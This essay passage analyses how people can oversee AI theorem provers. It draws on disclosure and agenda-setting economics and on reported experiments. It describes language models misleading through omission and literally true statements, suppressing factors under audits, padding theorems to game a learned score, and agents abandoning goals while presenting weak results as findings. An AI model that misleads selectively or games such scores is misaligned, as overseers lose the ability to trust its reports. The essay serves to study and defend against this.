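A manager whose value is exactly T must be indifferent between disclosing it and staying silent, so T equals this estimate. That gives T² + 2T − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is T = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Managers with values below about 0.41 don't disclose them.

Investors value silent companies correctly on average, because they allow for concealment. But they value a silent company at 0.41 even when its manager knows that it is worth nothing. The same valuation is too low for companies whose managers are silent because they don't know the value, since those companies are worth 0.5 on average.

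More generally, if the manager is uninformed with probability p, the threshold is √p/(1 + √p), and the manager is hiding something in a fraction 1 − √p of silences.

| Chance that the sender is informed | Values that stay hidden | Silences that conceal something |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | below 0.49 | 5% |
| 50% | below 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | below 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | below 0.09 | 90% |

Unravelling is complete only when the sender is certain to be informed. Even at 99%, the worst eleventh of the values stays hidden.

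An overseer is usually closer to Dye's investors than to Grossman's buyers, because provers often fail to settle a question. If she gets no theorem about the blocked valve, the prover may have found that the software is unsafe when the valve is blocked, or it may have failed to settle the question.

What she should infer from that silence depends on whether the prover reports the faults it finds. The seven theorems she receives look the same either way. Suppose that 30% of conditions are unsafe, and that the prover proves safety for half of the safe ones and finds the fault in 90% of the unsafe ones. If it reports both proofs and faults, the conditions it doesn't mention are the 35% of all conditions that are safe but unproved and the 3% that are unsafe. An unmentioned condition is then unsafe with probability 3/38, about 8%. If it reports only proofs, the unmentioned conditions include all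 30% that are unsafe, and the probability is 30/65, about 46%.

This is an inference from theory, since Dye's model is about managers, who profit when investors think well of their companies. Whether training gives any prover a similar bias towards reporting good news is an empirical question. But even if a prover reports everything, a company puts outsiders in the same position when it picks which of the prover's results to publish, as OpenAI's staff did in October.

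Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news, and that one study found they do so more often than voluntary disclosure models can explain. He suggests that they may want a reputation for openness or fear being sued if they keep quiet. Both reasons apply to companies that run provers, but it is less clear what would lead a prover itself to disclose bad news.

The ability to hide failures can also affect which projects people attempt. In *Disclosure and Choice*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) compare a project certain to be worth 4 with a gamble equally likely to be worth 0 or 6, an average of 3. The person choosing cares only about what an observer believes the project is worth. The observer cannot see the choice, and the person gets evidence of the outcome with some probability, say 40%.

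If the observer expects the safe project, she takes silence to mean 4. Someone who secretly takes the gamble can then stay silent after a 0 and reveal a 6, which makes the observer's average belief 4.4. So the observer cannot reasonably expect the safe project. When the chance of having evidence is 50% or less, the only equilibrium is the gamble, and the person gets an average of 3. Ben-Porath and colleagues find that the bias towards risk disappears if an opponent who wants the observer to think badly of the project is equally likely to have evidence.

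If this carries over to mathematics, a company that can hide failed attempts has a reason to give its prover spectacular problems it is unlikely to solve, even when a modest question would be worth more on average. The October collection is consistent with this, but also with the simpler explanation that companies like famous problems.

### Agenda control

So far the receiver has been trying to learn a fact. An overseer also makes choices, such as which project a prover should work on next, and she often picks from options the prover drew up.

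Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied a similar situation in local government. An official, whom they call the agenda setter, wants as large a budget as possible. The official proposes a budget, and voters can accept or reject it but cannot propose another. If they reject it, spending goes to a fall-back level set by law.

Suppose three voters want school budgets of $4 million, $6 million and $9 million. Each votes for whichever option is closer to the amount they want, and accepts the proposal if there is a tie. If anyone could make proposals, $6 million would win, because two of the three voters prefer it to anything lower and two prefer it to anything higher. But if one person chooses the proposal, and the budget will be $2 million if it fails, that person can get $10 million passed. The voter who wanted $6 million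 finds the two options equally bad and votes yes, as does the voter who wanted $9 million.

| Fall-back | Largest budget that passes |
|---|---|
| $0 | $12 million |
| $2 million | $10 million |
| $5 million | $7 million |
| $6 million | $6 million |

The voters vote freely and know exactly what they are choosing between, but the setter can still get up to twice what the middle voter wants. The setter gets more when the outcome of rejecting the proposal is worse.

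There is evidence of this from school budget votes in Oregon. Before 1987, the fall-back in many school districts, meaning the budget that applied if voters rejected the proposed one, was zero or close to it. From 1987 to 1990, the state guaranteed districts at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, find that this guarantee sharply limited districts' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fall-back.

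A good fall-back may not protect voters if the setter can keep making proposals. Suppose three voters each have $30, and a setter with nothing proposes new divisions of the $90. She first offers $31 each to Ann and Bob, nothing to Carol, and $28 to herself. Ann and Bob vote yes. She then offers $32 to Bob, $1 to Carol and $57 to herself, and Bob and Carol vote yes. Her third offer is $1 to Ann, $2 to Carol and $87 to herself, and Ann and Carol both gain.

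In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) prove that in many settings, including problems of dividing money, foresight does not protect voters from the agenda setter, even though it lets them see where her first offer leads and reject it. In every equilibrium of their model, the setter gets her favourite outcome, whatever the voters started with.

An overseer who cannot prove theorems herself may have to choose between the theorem a prover offers and no theorem at all. If the offered theorem uses a weak definition of "safe", she may reasonably accept it, even though she would have preferred a stronger definition that the prover could also have handled. This can happen without anyone deceiving her. Applying the Oregon evidence to provers is an inference, because that evidence concerns school officials who wanted larger budgets.

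### Definitions and lemmas that steer a library

Whoever writes the definitions has a similar power over what a theorem covers. The overseer might try to close the gap in the seven theorems by asking for a single theorem about every condition, and the prover might return this:

```
inductive Condition where
  | startUp | fullLoad | halfLoad | shutdown
  | powerCut | coldStart | cleaning

theorem safe_everywhere : ∀ c : Condition, Safe c := ...
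```

The theorem covers all seven members of `Condition`, but the blocked valve isn't one of them. Readers will notice the omission if they compare the list with the plant, but not if they only read the theorem's name and see that Lean accepts it.

Definitions also make some later theorems easier to prove and others harder. A library could describe a polynomial by its coefficients or by its roots, the numbers at which it equals zero. For example, x² − 3x + 2 has roots 1 and 2, and x − 3 has root 3. To multiply them in a library built on roots, you join the lists and get 1, 2 and 3. In a library built on coefficients, you have to work out x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6. Addition is easier with coefficients. The sum is x² − 2x − 1, but its roots are 1 + √2 and 1 − √2, and no simple rule gets these from 1, 2 and 3.

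Both descriptions are correct, and a proof checker accepts theorems in either. But theorems about products are easy to prove in one library, and theorems about sums are easy to prove in the other. People can connect the two descriptions, but the general case requires the fundamental theorem of algebra, which guarantees that every non-constant polynomial has a complex root.

Lemmas add to the effect, because proving one makes related theorems quicker to prove. Suppose a prover can work on theorems about the plant's steady running or about emergencies. Each theorem about steady running is worth 1 unit to the overseer, and each theorem about emergencies is worth 2. The first theorem on either subject takes ten hours, and each theorem cuts the time for the next one on the same subject by a fifth. At the start, theorems about emergencies are the better choice, at 0.2 units an hour against 0.1.

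Now suppose the prover has already proved four theorems about steady running before the overseer makes her first choice. The next one takes 4.1 hours, so it yields 0.24 units an hour, while a theorem about emergencies still yields 0.2. If she goes by value per hour, she will choose steady running, and each theorem she adds will make that choice look better. If the first four had been about emergencies, the next emergency theorem would yield 0.49 units an hour. Each of her choices is sensible given the figures she has, but the first four theorems largely determined what she chose.

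The figures in this example are invented, and the claim that provers will steer libraries in this way is an inference. Some observations support the mechanism. In Tao's formalization project, a gap in the library led to a simpler argument, which shows that a library's contents affect how people prove things. Gangloff found that a definition's past use predicts its later use, and that its form adds nothing to the prediction. This also fits the mechanism, but a good definition would be popular at both dates anyway.

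A team can also undo an early choice by replacing a definition and repairing the proofs that relied on it, and provers should make those repairs much less work. This is probably the best reason to think that libraries written by provers will be easier to change than those written by people. But provers also make it easier to add new proofs, and someone still has to notice that the old definition was poor. None of the figures the overseer saw in the example would have shown her that.

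### Experiments on selective truth

All the experiments in this part tested language models in conversations, games or written reports, and none tested a theorem prover. They provide evidence about whether language models mislead people with accurate statements, but provers that use these models may or may not do the same.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) defines fabrication as producing false content, omission as leaving out relevant true information (including caveats), and pragmatic distortion as making technically true statements that mislead through framing, emphasis or implication. A proof checker stops a prover from presenting a false theorem as proved, but it does not prevent omission or pragmatic distortion.

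A test in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) shows the difference between a false answer and a misleading one. In one version, Gemini 3.1 Pro played the seller of a used car, with a strong incentive to sell and permissive instructions. A scripted buyer asked about the mileage, and the model said 90,000 km when the true figure was 150,000. The scoring rule classed this answer as false. The buyer then asked about accidents. The car had been in two minor collisions, and the model described "a couple of very minor cosmetic bumps", then praised the new paint. The rule classed this answer as misleading. A fact-checker would have caught the false mileage but might well have accepted the answer about accidents.

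In *Used Car Salesbots* (2026), five models bargained with one another as buyers and sellers, and in some trials only one side knew the relevant facts. A language-model judge rated the informed side's honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 meant an outright lie and 2 was neutral. All five models scored well below 2. As informed sellers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 1.09 and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 1.04. The models rarely lied outright, but they regularly made misleading claims or withheld information that would have helped the other side.

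Bargaining encourages this behaviour, and human sellers rarely volunteer their car's faults either. The buyers' credulity is more worrying, because unravelling works only if the receiver is suspicious of silence. As the uninformed buyer, Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.58 for credulity and Opus 4.7 scored 2.28. Both were more trusting than the judge's neutral standard while the sellers were misleading them.

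Training can make misleading truths more harmful. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined an assistant before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Evaluators made decisions after talking to the assistant, and a regression estimated how much each of four kinds of misleading talk reduced the value of those decisions. The estimated effect of paltering, which means misleading someone with literally true statements, went from −0.49 before the training to −0.89 after it, making it the most harmful of the four. These figures measure the damage associated with paltering when it occurs, not how often it occurs.

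Developers can also train a model to withhold information without making it less truthful. *Loyal Agents* (2026) trained agents to protect the interests of the person they represent by withholding information that the person may legitimately keep private. A judge model flagged false or misleading statements in 500 replies from each model, and people verified the flags. The trained agents leaked less and did not misrepresent more. This use is benign, and the study excluded cases in which the law requires disclosure. But the result suggests that a prover could learn to withhold theorems while reporting only correct ones, and that tests for false statements would not detect this.

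Incentives also affect what a model leaves out. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to choose a report on the factors behind an answer, knowing that the report would be audited. Under one rule, the audit depended on what the report contained, so models could gain by leaving factors out. Under another, the audit did not depend on the report's contents, and the truthful report earned the highest reward. When shown the reward for each report, models overwhelmingly suppressed factors under the first rule and told the truth under the second. When given only a description of the rule, they chose the truthful report much less often.

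A proof checker is an extreme case of an audit that depends on the report, because it examines only what the prover submits. Whether a prover's training would reward it for exploiting this must again be inferred. In 98.4% of the same study's 600 simulated cases, making at least a tenth of the auditing independent of the report was enough to make truth the best choice.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which tested eight models in a classic advice game. The adviser knows a number and wants the listener to act on a slightly higher one. The listener cannot verify the advice, and in the standard solution the adviser gives only a vague range. The models didn't do this on their own. They typically reported the true number plus the shift they wanted, so a listener who knew this could subtract the shift and recover the true number.

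Models that reason before answering could play the vague strategy when told how many ranges to use. The strongest named the exact ranges in 84% to 99% of its messages. But in 29 of 32 settings, being vague left the adviser worse off, because the listener had already learned to correct for the shift. The study therefore shows that models that could be strategically vague were not vague by default, in a game where candour usually gave the adviser a better result. It does not show what they would do where vagueness helps the adviser, a limit stated in its conclusion.

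*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) tested language models on narratives that used genuine fragments of evidence to point to a claim the evidence did not support. The models' responses followed similar patterns when the fragments did establish the claim. If that holds more widely, an overseer who relies on a language model to read a prover's output cannot tell from the model's reactions whether a set of true statements has informed or misled it.

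To test a prover directly, an experimenter would need to know everything it has found. MixTalk, a game described in *Verification Required* (2026), has some of the right features. One model holds several private facts and is penalized for each one it states, and another has tools that can check claims about some of them. If the private facts were theorems and the tool were a proof checker, an experimenter could count the unwelcome theorems that the prover found and left out.

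## Ways to direct a prover whose proofs are all checked

An overseer can guard against a misleading selection of theorems by choosing some of them herself. She cannot choose them all, because provers can produce results faster than people can ask for them. AI companies already face this problem in their own research, and two have published figures on how much they delegate.

### How much people already delegate

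In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still choose what to research, which results to follow up, and when to expand, pause or release a system. Agents do much of the remaining work. By mid-August the research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour.

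OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of research work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. This is weak evidence that people make the plans, because a plan takes few words. An agent could settle the next six months of a project in one sentence after writing ten thousand lines of code. The company's more useful figure is that, over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

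In the same month, Anthropic proposed a regular measure of AI's share of its research and development in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the Epoch AI scale it uses, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, the AI performs large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

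Only the description of AL5 includes identifying the problem, so Claude could lead all of Anthropic's research while people chose every question. Depending on the prompt, an AL4 task can leave the AI almost no choice ("Prove this formal statement") or a great deal ("find out why the software is unreliable"). The index counts both as work that Claude leads.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. According to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

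Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what happens when people leave nearly all the judgment to AI agents. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and web access. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers, gave them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

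The agents started well, proposing directions much like those in the original research. They then dismissed these ideas after testing them on small datasets they had compiled by hand or generated, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with it.

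Two papers are a small sample, the reviewers knew that AI had written them, and stronger models have appeared since. The pattern is still relevant to provers, because an agent that settles for an easy dataset makes the same mistake as a prover that settles for a weak formal statement. Systems have improved much faster at tasks with a fixed test of success than at other tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems could reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data about 20% of the time in 2024, and had saturated the benchmark for this task fifteen months later.

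The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude generates more code, human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company sees this as an example of Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one part of a process reveals the next slowest part. A proof checker removes the need to review proofs, so the next bottleneck is the time people spend choosing questions and judging answers. If a project takes eight hours of proving and two hours of choosing and judging, a prover that works instantly makes the project five times as fast. Any further gain requires people to spend less time on those two tasks.

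### Questions and menus

An overseer and a prover can divide the choices in several ways, and each way gives the overseer a different job and a different guarantee.

| Arrangement | What the overseer does | What she can have certified |
|---|---|---|
| People pose every question | Writes each question and approves its formal statement | Each answer |
| The prover offers a menu | Picks a project from its suggestions | Each answer, but not the menu |
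| Results carry a proof of relevance | States a goal | That the result and some remaining claims imply the goal |
| A learned score ranks results | Reads the top of the list | Each result, but not its rank |
| Rival provers look for omissions | Weighs their objections | Any objection that is itself a theorem |
| Every attempt goes on record | Reads or samples the record | That the record is complete, if she controls the computers |
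| Judgment waits for later use | Keeps results provisionally | Which later proofs use a result |

Having people pose every question is the safest arrangement, but it is slow. OpenAI's October results took an average of three hours per question, and a prover working at that rate can attempt eight a day. If a person needs an hour to write a question and check its formal statement, one prover keeps one person busy full time. Mint reported that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August. Most were presumably not proving theorems, but no company could hire a questioner for each.

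The overseer also gets answers only to questions she has thought of. If it never occurs to her that a valve in the chemical plant might be blocked, she will not ask whether the software can handle it. A prover that noticed the fault while working on something else would have no way to report it.

A menu takes less of her time and can include questions she would have missed. The results of Kirgis and colleagues suggest that current systems can draw up a sensible menu when a person supplies the general question, since the first ideas of the agents in their study resembled the experts' own. The danger, which Romer and Rosenthal found in school budgets, is that whoever drafts the options can influence the outcome without restricting anyone's vote.

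She can test for this by mixing in options that the prover did not choose. If people have compiled a list of open questions about the plant, each menu can show eight of the prover's suggestions and two questions drawn at random from the list, without labels. If the two kinds are equally good, she will pick a random question about a fifth of the time. If she picks one much more often than that, the prover is offering her poor options. She needs to make dozens of choices to tell the difference, and the test cannot reveal a good question that is missing from both sources.

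### Proofs that a result serves a goal

It seems natural to have the checker test relevance too. The overseer states a goal G, such as "the software is safe in all ten conditions", and accepts a result R only if it comes with a checked proof that R implies G.

This rule is too strict to be useful. If R is a theorem and R implies G, then G is also a theorem and the prover has finished. The rule would reject a proof that the software is safe during start-up, because nine conditions would remain.

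The overseer could instead let the prover list what is still missing. It would then supply R, some unproved claims S, and a checked proof that R and S together imply G. For the start-up theorem, S would be the claim that the software is safe in the other nine conditions. But a prover could also submit this certificate:

```
theorem relevant : (271 * 38 = 10298 ∧ PlantSafe) → PlantSafe :=
  fun h => h.2
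```

Here R is the multiplication and S is the goal itself. The kernel accepts the proof, which takes the pair of claims and returns the second. The certificate is useful only if S is easier to prove than G, or is at least a worthwhile target, and the kernel does not check either condition.

One remedy is to settle the plan first. Mathematicians who formalize long proofs often begin with a blueprint, a list of lemmas and their dependencies, and collaborators then prove the lemmas separately. The overseer could approve such a list, have the checker confirm that the lemmas together imply the goal, and count a result as relevant if it proves one of them. This prevents the trick with the multiplication, but progress through the list can still mislead her. In the plant, seven of the ten lemmas are true and three are false. After seven proofs the prover could report that the project is 70% complete,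 although the goal is false and the project can never be completed.

She could also measure whether R helps. Suppose the prover attempts 50 open lemmas from the plan without R and proves 5, then attempts them again with R in its library and proves 12. If the gap persists when she repeats the test, R is useful to that prover. The result may not hold for a stronger prover, which might have proved all 12 without R.

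Logicians have a stricter method called reverse mathematics, which Harvey Friedman started in the 1970s. They work in a system of axioms too weak to prove G and show that G becomes provable when they add R. There, theorems no longer all imply one another, so an implication from R to G is informative. But someone has to choose the weak system and show that it does not already prove G, which can be harder than the original problem. The method suits questions about the foundations of mathematics better than questions about a plant.

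Even a perfect certificate of relevance only shows that a theorem is relevant to the chosen goal. If the programmer who needed large primes had made it her goal to prove a fixed limit on the gaps between primes, a refutation would have been completely relevant to that goal but would not have helped her.

### Training a prover to raise a score

With a learned score, the overseer doesn't have to state a goal. But even in favourable conditions, if the score were as accurate as Gangloff's, only five or six of 20 important results would be on her reading list of 50. That figure assumes the prover's results were not produced to score well.

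Gangloff infers what people find interesting from the results they single out. He assumes that the more interesting a result is to someone, the more likely they are to single it out, and he calls this monotone selection. The assumption is reasonable for theorems that people wrote for reasons other than raising the resulting score. If a company trains a prover to raise that score, the prover will start to produce theorems unlike any that people were choosing between, and the old choices will be little evidence of how interesting the new theorems are.

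His weights favour deep proofs that draw on several areas and are long relative to their statements. Here is a simplified score in the same spirit. It counts the earlier results in the longest chain that a theorem rests on, adds ten points for each area its proof uses, and subtracts the length of the statement in words and symbols. The figures are invented.

| Theorem | Chain | Areas | Length | Score |
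|---|---|---|---|---|
| 271 × 38 = 10,298 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| A new lemma that other people need | 40 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, the four-colour theorem and the multiplication, joined by "and" | 201 | 4 | 21 | 220 |
| The same statement under a new name | 201 | 4 | 1 | 240 |

In Lean, the last entry would look like this:

```
def Harmony : Prop :=
  FermatLastTheorem ∧ FourColour ∧ 271 * 38 = 10298

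theorem harmony : Harmony := ⟨fermat, fourColour, product⟩
```

The theorem contains no new mathematics, but it scores six times as much as the useful lemma. The penalty for long statements does not help, because a definition can let one word stand for any amount of text. If the overseer forbids "and", the prover can write that every statement on a list is true, which means the same thing. The overseer can block each trick once she has seen it.

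How much damage this does depends on how many results the prover produces, even if the score is equally good. Suppose that one result in 1,000 is padded in this way and that every padded result outscores every unpadded one. If the prover produces 1,000 results, one of the 50 that the overseer reads is padded, which is only a nuisance. If it produces 20,000, 20 of the 50 are padded, and if it produces 50,000, all of them are.

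Training makes this worse because it also makes the prover write padded statements more often. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. If each round of training doubles the odds of a padded statement, padding will grow from one result in 1,000 to about half of all results in ten rounds. This can happen without any intent to deceive, as long as the prover produces a few padded statements by chance at the start.

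Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using answers to ordinary instructions instead of theorems. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large "gold" model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's ratings, then optimised a language model against each proxy. Both scores rose at first, but with further optimisation the gold score levelled off and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

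They found simple formulas for the gold score. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised model's outputs have moved from the original model's. If the system generates many answers and keeps the one the proxy rates highest, the gold score is about

```
gold score = d × (α − β × d)
```

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The score is highest at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, by which point all the benefit has gone. Reinforcement learning followed a similar formula with the logarithm of d in the bracket. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem without removing it.

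The closest evidence about formal mathematics comes from the study by Zhang and colleagues, in which a translation agent used Lean's error messages to get more statements to compile but lost the meaning of many of them. That agent retried after errors, though, and was not trained on them. Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic was a cruder case.

An overseer can limit the damage by using the score to rank finished results but not in training. She can also read a random sample of results to check whether high scores still go with good results. Stopping the optimisation early helps too, but choosing when to stop requires the human judgments that the score was meant to replace.

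### Rivals, records and waiting

In the plant example, the overseer did not know about the blocked valve. A second prover could tell her if she rewarded it for finding what the first had left out. It could also support its objection with a checked proof that the software is unsafe when the valve is blocked. This approach suits omissions because one counterexample is enough to show that a report leaves out something important, while it is hard to prove that a report leaves out nothing important.

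Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a general version in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the more useful and truthful information. The judge in their test was a program that identified a handwritten digit from a few of its pixels. One agent argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and each could reveal only real pixels, so neither could lie about the image. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

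This is a rare experiment in which the agents could mislead only by choosing which truths to reveal, and competition between them helped a great deal. But the judge was a program and every image had one right answer. The question of whether a theorem is important may not have one right answer.

The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied the general question in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). They found that competition between the parties may be unnecessary if the decision maker is sophisticated and knows what information exists and what the parties want. Competition does not generally make up for a lack of that knowledge, but it can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

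The overseer should therefore reward the second prover for the omissions it finds, and not for the first prover's success. Two companies competing to prove famous theorems do not meet this condition, because neither gains by revealing that famous problems are a poor guide to what mathematics needs.

Using a rival prover to look for faults doesn't help if both provers miss the same ones. If each misses 10% of faults, only 1% escape both when the misses are independent, but 10% escape when the provers come from the same model and miss the same faults. The rival can also raise so many true but trivial objections that the person directing the provers needs a way to rank them.

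A full record of attempts addresses the same problem without a second prover. If the overseer runs the prover on her own computers, she can log every question it tries and every result it finds, so it cannot hide the bad ones. Kirgis and colleagues note that a developer who submits AI-written papers to conferences can report the acceptances and omit the failures. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues learned from the log in their own study that the agents had given up their main aims on the first day.

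Outsiders depend on what the company lets them see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know which important evidence was withheld, though they cannot check it. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The same objection might apply to publishing a full record of a prover's attempts.

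Someone also has to decide which parts of a complete record to read. In Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents, for example, one system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a person, according to Mint. Software therefore chooses which flagged transcripts people see. Failures are hard to interpret too, because a log entry of "no proof found" could mean that the claim is false, that it is very hard to prove, or that the prover gave up early.

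The last arrangement is for the overseer to keep new definitions and theorems provisionally and judge them by what people later do with them. Gangloff's results support this for definitions but not for theorems. Later use was the best predictor of which definitions people mark as important. The wait can be long. More than fifty years passed between Radon's formula and the first medical scanner. If the later users are also provers, she would have to exclude each prover's citations of its own work, because a prover could make a lemma look useful by citing it often. She can wait only where a bad choice does no harm in the meantime, which rules out the plant.

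### A checked theorem in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Engineers write them for railways, nuclear plants and chemical works. A checked theorem can be part of the argument, but it can only be about a mathematical model of the system, so the rest of the case has to connect the model to the real system.

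Suppose the plant has a tank 3 metres high. Incoming liquid raises the level by at most 1 centimetre a second. A gauge measures the level to within 5 centimetres. The software reads the gauge once a second and orders the inlet valve to close as soon as the reading reaches 2.5 metres. The valve takes at most 20 seconds to close.

One second before the order, the gauge read less than 2.5 metres, so the true level was below 2.55. When the software gives the order, the level is therefore at most 2.56 metres. It can rise by another 0.2 metres while the valve closes, which makes 2.76 metres. In Lean, with h for the level in metres and T for the time of the order in seconds, the theorem could read:

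```
theorem no_overflow (h : ℝ → ℝ) (T : ℝ)
    (trigger : h T ≤ 2.56)
    (rise : ∀ s t, s ≤ t → h t ≤ h s + 0.01 * (t - s))
    (closed : ∀ t, T + 20 ≤ t → h t ≤ h (T + 20)) :
    ∀ t, T ≤ t → h t < 3 := ...
```

A prover would find the proof easily, and the kernel would confirm that a tank satisfying `trigger`, `rise` and `closed` never overflows after time T. Whether this tank satisfies them is a matter for different people:

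| Assumption | What would make it false | Who can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| `trigger` | The gauge sticks or reads too low | The technician who calibrates it |
| `rise` | A second pipe feeds the tank, or someone fits a bigger pump | The process engineer |
| `closed` | The valve is slow, leaks or is blocked | The maintenance team |

The table omits an assumption that is not among the hypotheses. The theorem covers only times after T, so it assumes that the software gives the order. If the gauge sticks at 2.4 metres, the order never comes, and the tank can overflow without contradicting the theorem. Something similar happened in December 2005 at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. A gauge stuck while a tank was filling with petrol, and a separate switch that should have stopped the flow also failed. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded.

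Because the proof needs every hypothesis, the formal statement also gives engineers a list of things to test and shows their safety margin. The tank stays below 3 metres as long as the valve closes in less than 44 seconds, so a valve that takes 30 seconds is a reason for maintenance but not for a shutdown. But the list is complete only for this conclusion. Someone still has to decide whether overflow is the real danger, since the liquid might overheat at a safe level.

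*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three programs whose core parts had machine-checked proofs. It found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. All of them came from false assumptions that the verified parts relied on, mostly where verified code met unverified code. This suggests that an overseer with limited time should spend it checking the assumptions.

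A prover could also help with this by looking for the weakest assumptions that still give the conclusion, or by building a model in which one assumption fails and the tank overflows. But it cannot find the second pipe unless somebody has put it in the model, so a person has to inspect the plant.

### Who can judge automated alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend. OpenAI hopes to automate it, reasoning that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher, but says it cannot assume progress in alignment will keep pace with capabilities. Anthropic is already doing some of this work. Mint reports that in a sample week in July, safety took about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part that AI itself drove.

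People who delegate this research face the overseer's problem with much more at stake. They need to know whether a result is relevant to the systems they are about to build, which may be more capable than they are. Researchers disagree about whether people can make that judgment.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) that outsourcing works badly for customers who do not understand what they need, because they ask for the wrong thing and cannot recognise good work when they get it. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) he adds that the most likely disaster involves an AI that produces plausible but worthless solutions, which a company accepts and then relies on to build a far more powerful AI, rather than an AI that schemes against its makers. Proof checkers do not remove this worry, since a correctly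 proved theorem about an irrelevant model would pass every check.

Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, took the opposite view in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), arguing that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it, including in alignment research. Reviewing a paper takes far less effort than writing one. If he is right, people can direct researchers more capable than they are, as long as they can tell good finished work from bad.

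In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith thinks there is a real chance of success and many ways to fail. He separates research that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods from conceptual research, where they have to rely much more on judging arguments. He is more hopeful about the first kind and suggests that progress there could help with the second. A checked theorem involves both kinds of evaluation, since its proof is extremely easy to evaluate but the claim that its model describes a real AI system may be as hard to judge as philosophy.

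The assumptions in an alignment theorem can be harder to test than those about the tank. Engineers can close the tank's valve a hundred times and time it. An alignment theorem might assume that a system behaves the same way whether or not it believes people are watching, and there is no accepted test of that assumption for a system clever enough to recognise tests.

The study by Kirgis and colleagues gives some support to each side. The original authors easily rejected the agents' papers and rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. But they had spent months on the same questions, which an overseer usually has not. The papers were also easy to reject because the writing was dense and the conclusions did not follow from the evidence, whereas Wentworth's argument concerns work that looks good.

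Ordinary reviewers do less well. Kirgis and colleagues describe how NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. This gives little support to Leike's claim that reviewing is enough, though a conference reviewer has only a few hours, while a company deciding whether to trust a safety result could spend months.

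In mathematics, experts could tell that the Google DeepMind agent had solved a misstated version of an Erdős problem because the intended question was on record. In alignment, people are still arguing over what the question is, so Wentworth's concern seems to apply more to the choice of problem and the assumptions than to the quality of the finished argument.

Researchers could test part of this by extending the method Kirgis and colleagues used. They could take a set of AI-written papers, plant in some of the papers a flaw that makes a well-written result irrelevant, and give the same set to the original authors and to equally able experts who had never worked on the question. If the outside experts caught nearly as many flaws as the original authors, that would favour Leike's view. If only people who had already done the research could catch them, delegating research would save much less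 human work than its advocates expect.
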